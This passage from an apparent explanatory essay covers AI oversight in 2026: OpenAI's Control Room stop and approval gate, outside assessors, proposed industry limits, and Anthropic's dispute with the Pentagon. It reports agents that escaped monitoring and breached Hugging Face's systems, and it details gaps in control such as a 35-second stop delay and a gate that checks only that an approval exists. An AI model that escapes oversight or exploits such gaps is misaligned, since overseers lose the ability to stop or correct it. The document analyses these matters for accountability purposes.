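A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the software stores recent authorisations for a short time to handle the volume of requests. In that time, 1,000 agents each acting once every five seconds could take 7,000 actions. Detection usually takes much longer. In the September breach, 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring, which raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI was testing the monitoring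 on an attack it already knew about.

Control Room mainly provides an override that stops jobs. It also has a gate, which requires an approved safety case for any job that uses agents. The software can only check that the approval exists, so a poor safety case with a valid approval would get through. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent tests, or figures on how often it has stopped jobs or acted on false alerts. Raj and CIOL describe who can stop a job but do not mention anyone who can restart one or exempt it from the check.

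### Outside assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The same week, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleged the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

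The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

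Apollo may publish its conclusions and must list the questions it could not assess, so its reports should keep unresolved findings visible. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

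Critics say the access falls far short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

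The restriction on conversations matters most for overrides. Files can show that somebody approved a safety case, but an employee may be the only person who knows that the approver ignored an objection. The Presidential Commission learned about the pressure on Thiokol's engineers by questioning them, because the signed telefax did not mention it.

According to thezvi, none of the four assessments examines the main question, whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce may come closer to examining this in early 2027, when it hopes to receive information on how test results affect release decisions. As thezvi and Boise State Public Radio describe the programme, the assessors investigate and report but have no vote on a release.

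On 1 December InfoCom reported a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for industry-wide limits. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Shared limits would weaken the excuse that a competitor has gone ahead, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them and therefore who could grant an exception.

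### The Pentagon's demand

In each of these cases, a company decided whether to follow its own rules. In another case, an outside authority, the Pentagon, demanded that Anthropic lift its limits. Anthropic had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. The terms ruled out using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without any human involvement.

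In early 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses of its models, and gave it until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The law provides this label mainly for cases where an adversary might use a supplier to sabotage or spy on government systems.

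Anthropic sued in March. It claimed that the government was punishing it for its views in violation of the First Amendment, had denied it a fair procedure, and had exceeded its statutory powers. The government argued that the military, not a contractor, must decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier able to restrict its product during an operation was a security risk. It called Anthropic's refusal business conduct rather than protected speech.

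On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. On 8 April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case.

The government reasonably objects to letting a company veto lawful military decisions, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. Still, a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily go to another supplier, and the legal dispute was largely about penalties beyond losing the contract.

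Anthropic's two limits also have different grounds. It objected to autonomous weapons partly because it found that current models are not reliable enough. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires appropriate human judgment, but even clear legal authority to use a weapon does not make its model more reliable. The limit on surveillance is a judgment about what the company should help a government do, which no test of the model could settle.

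The supply-chain label has the same ambiguity as the word "approved". It is supposed to record a finding about a threat, but if officials applied it because Anthropic would not change its terms, as Lin thought likely, they presented a decision as a finding.

According to a Business Today headline from autumn 2026, Anthropic was still on a Pentagon blacklist while it expanded its work for the rest of the government under a new agreement with the General Services Administration, the agency that buys for federal departments.
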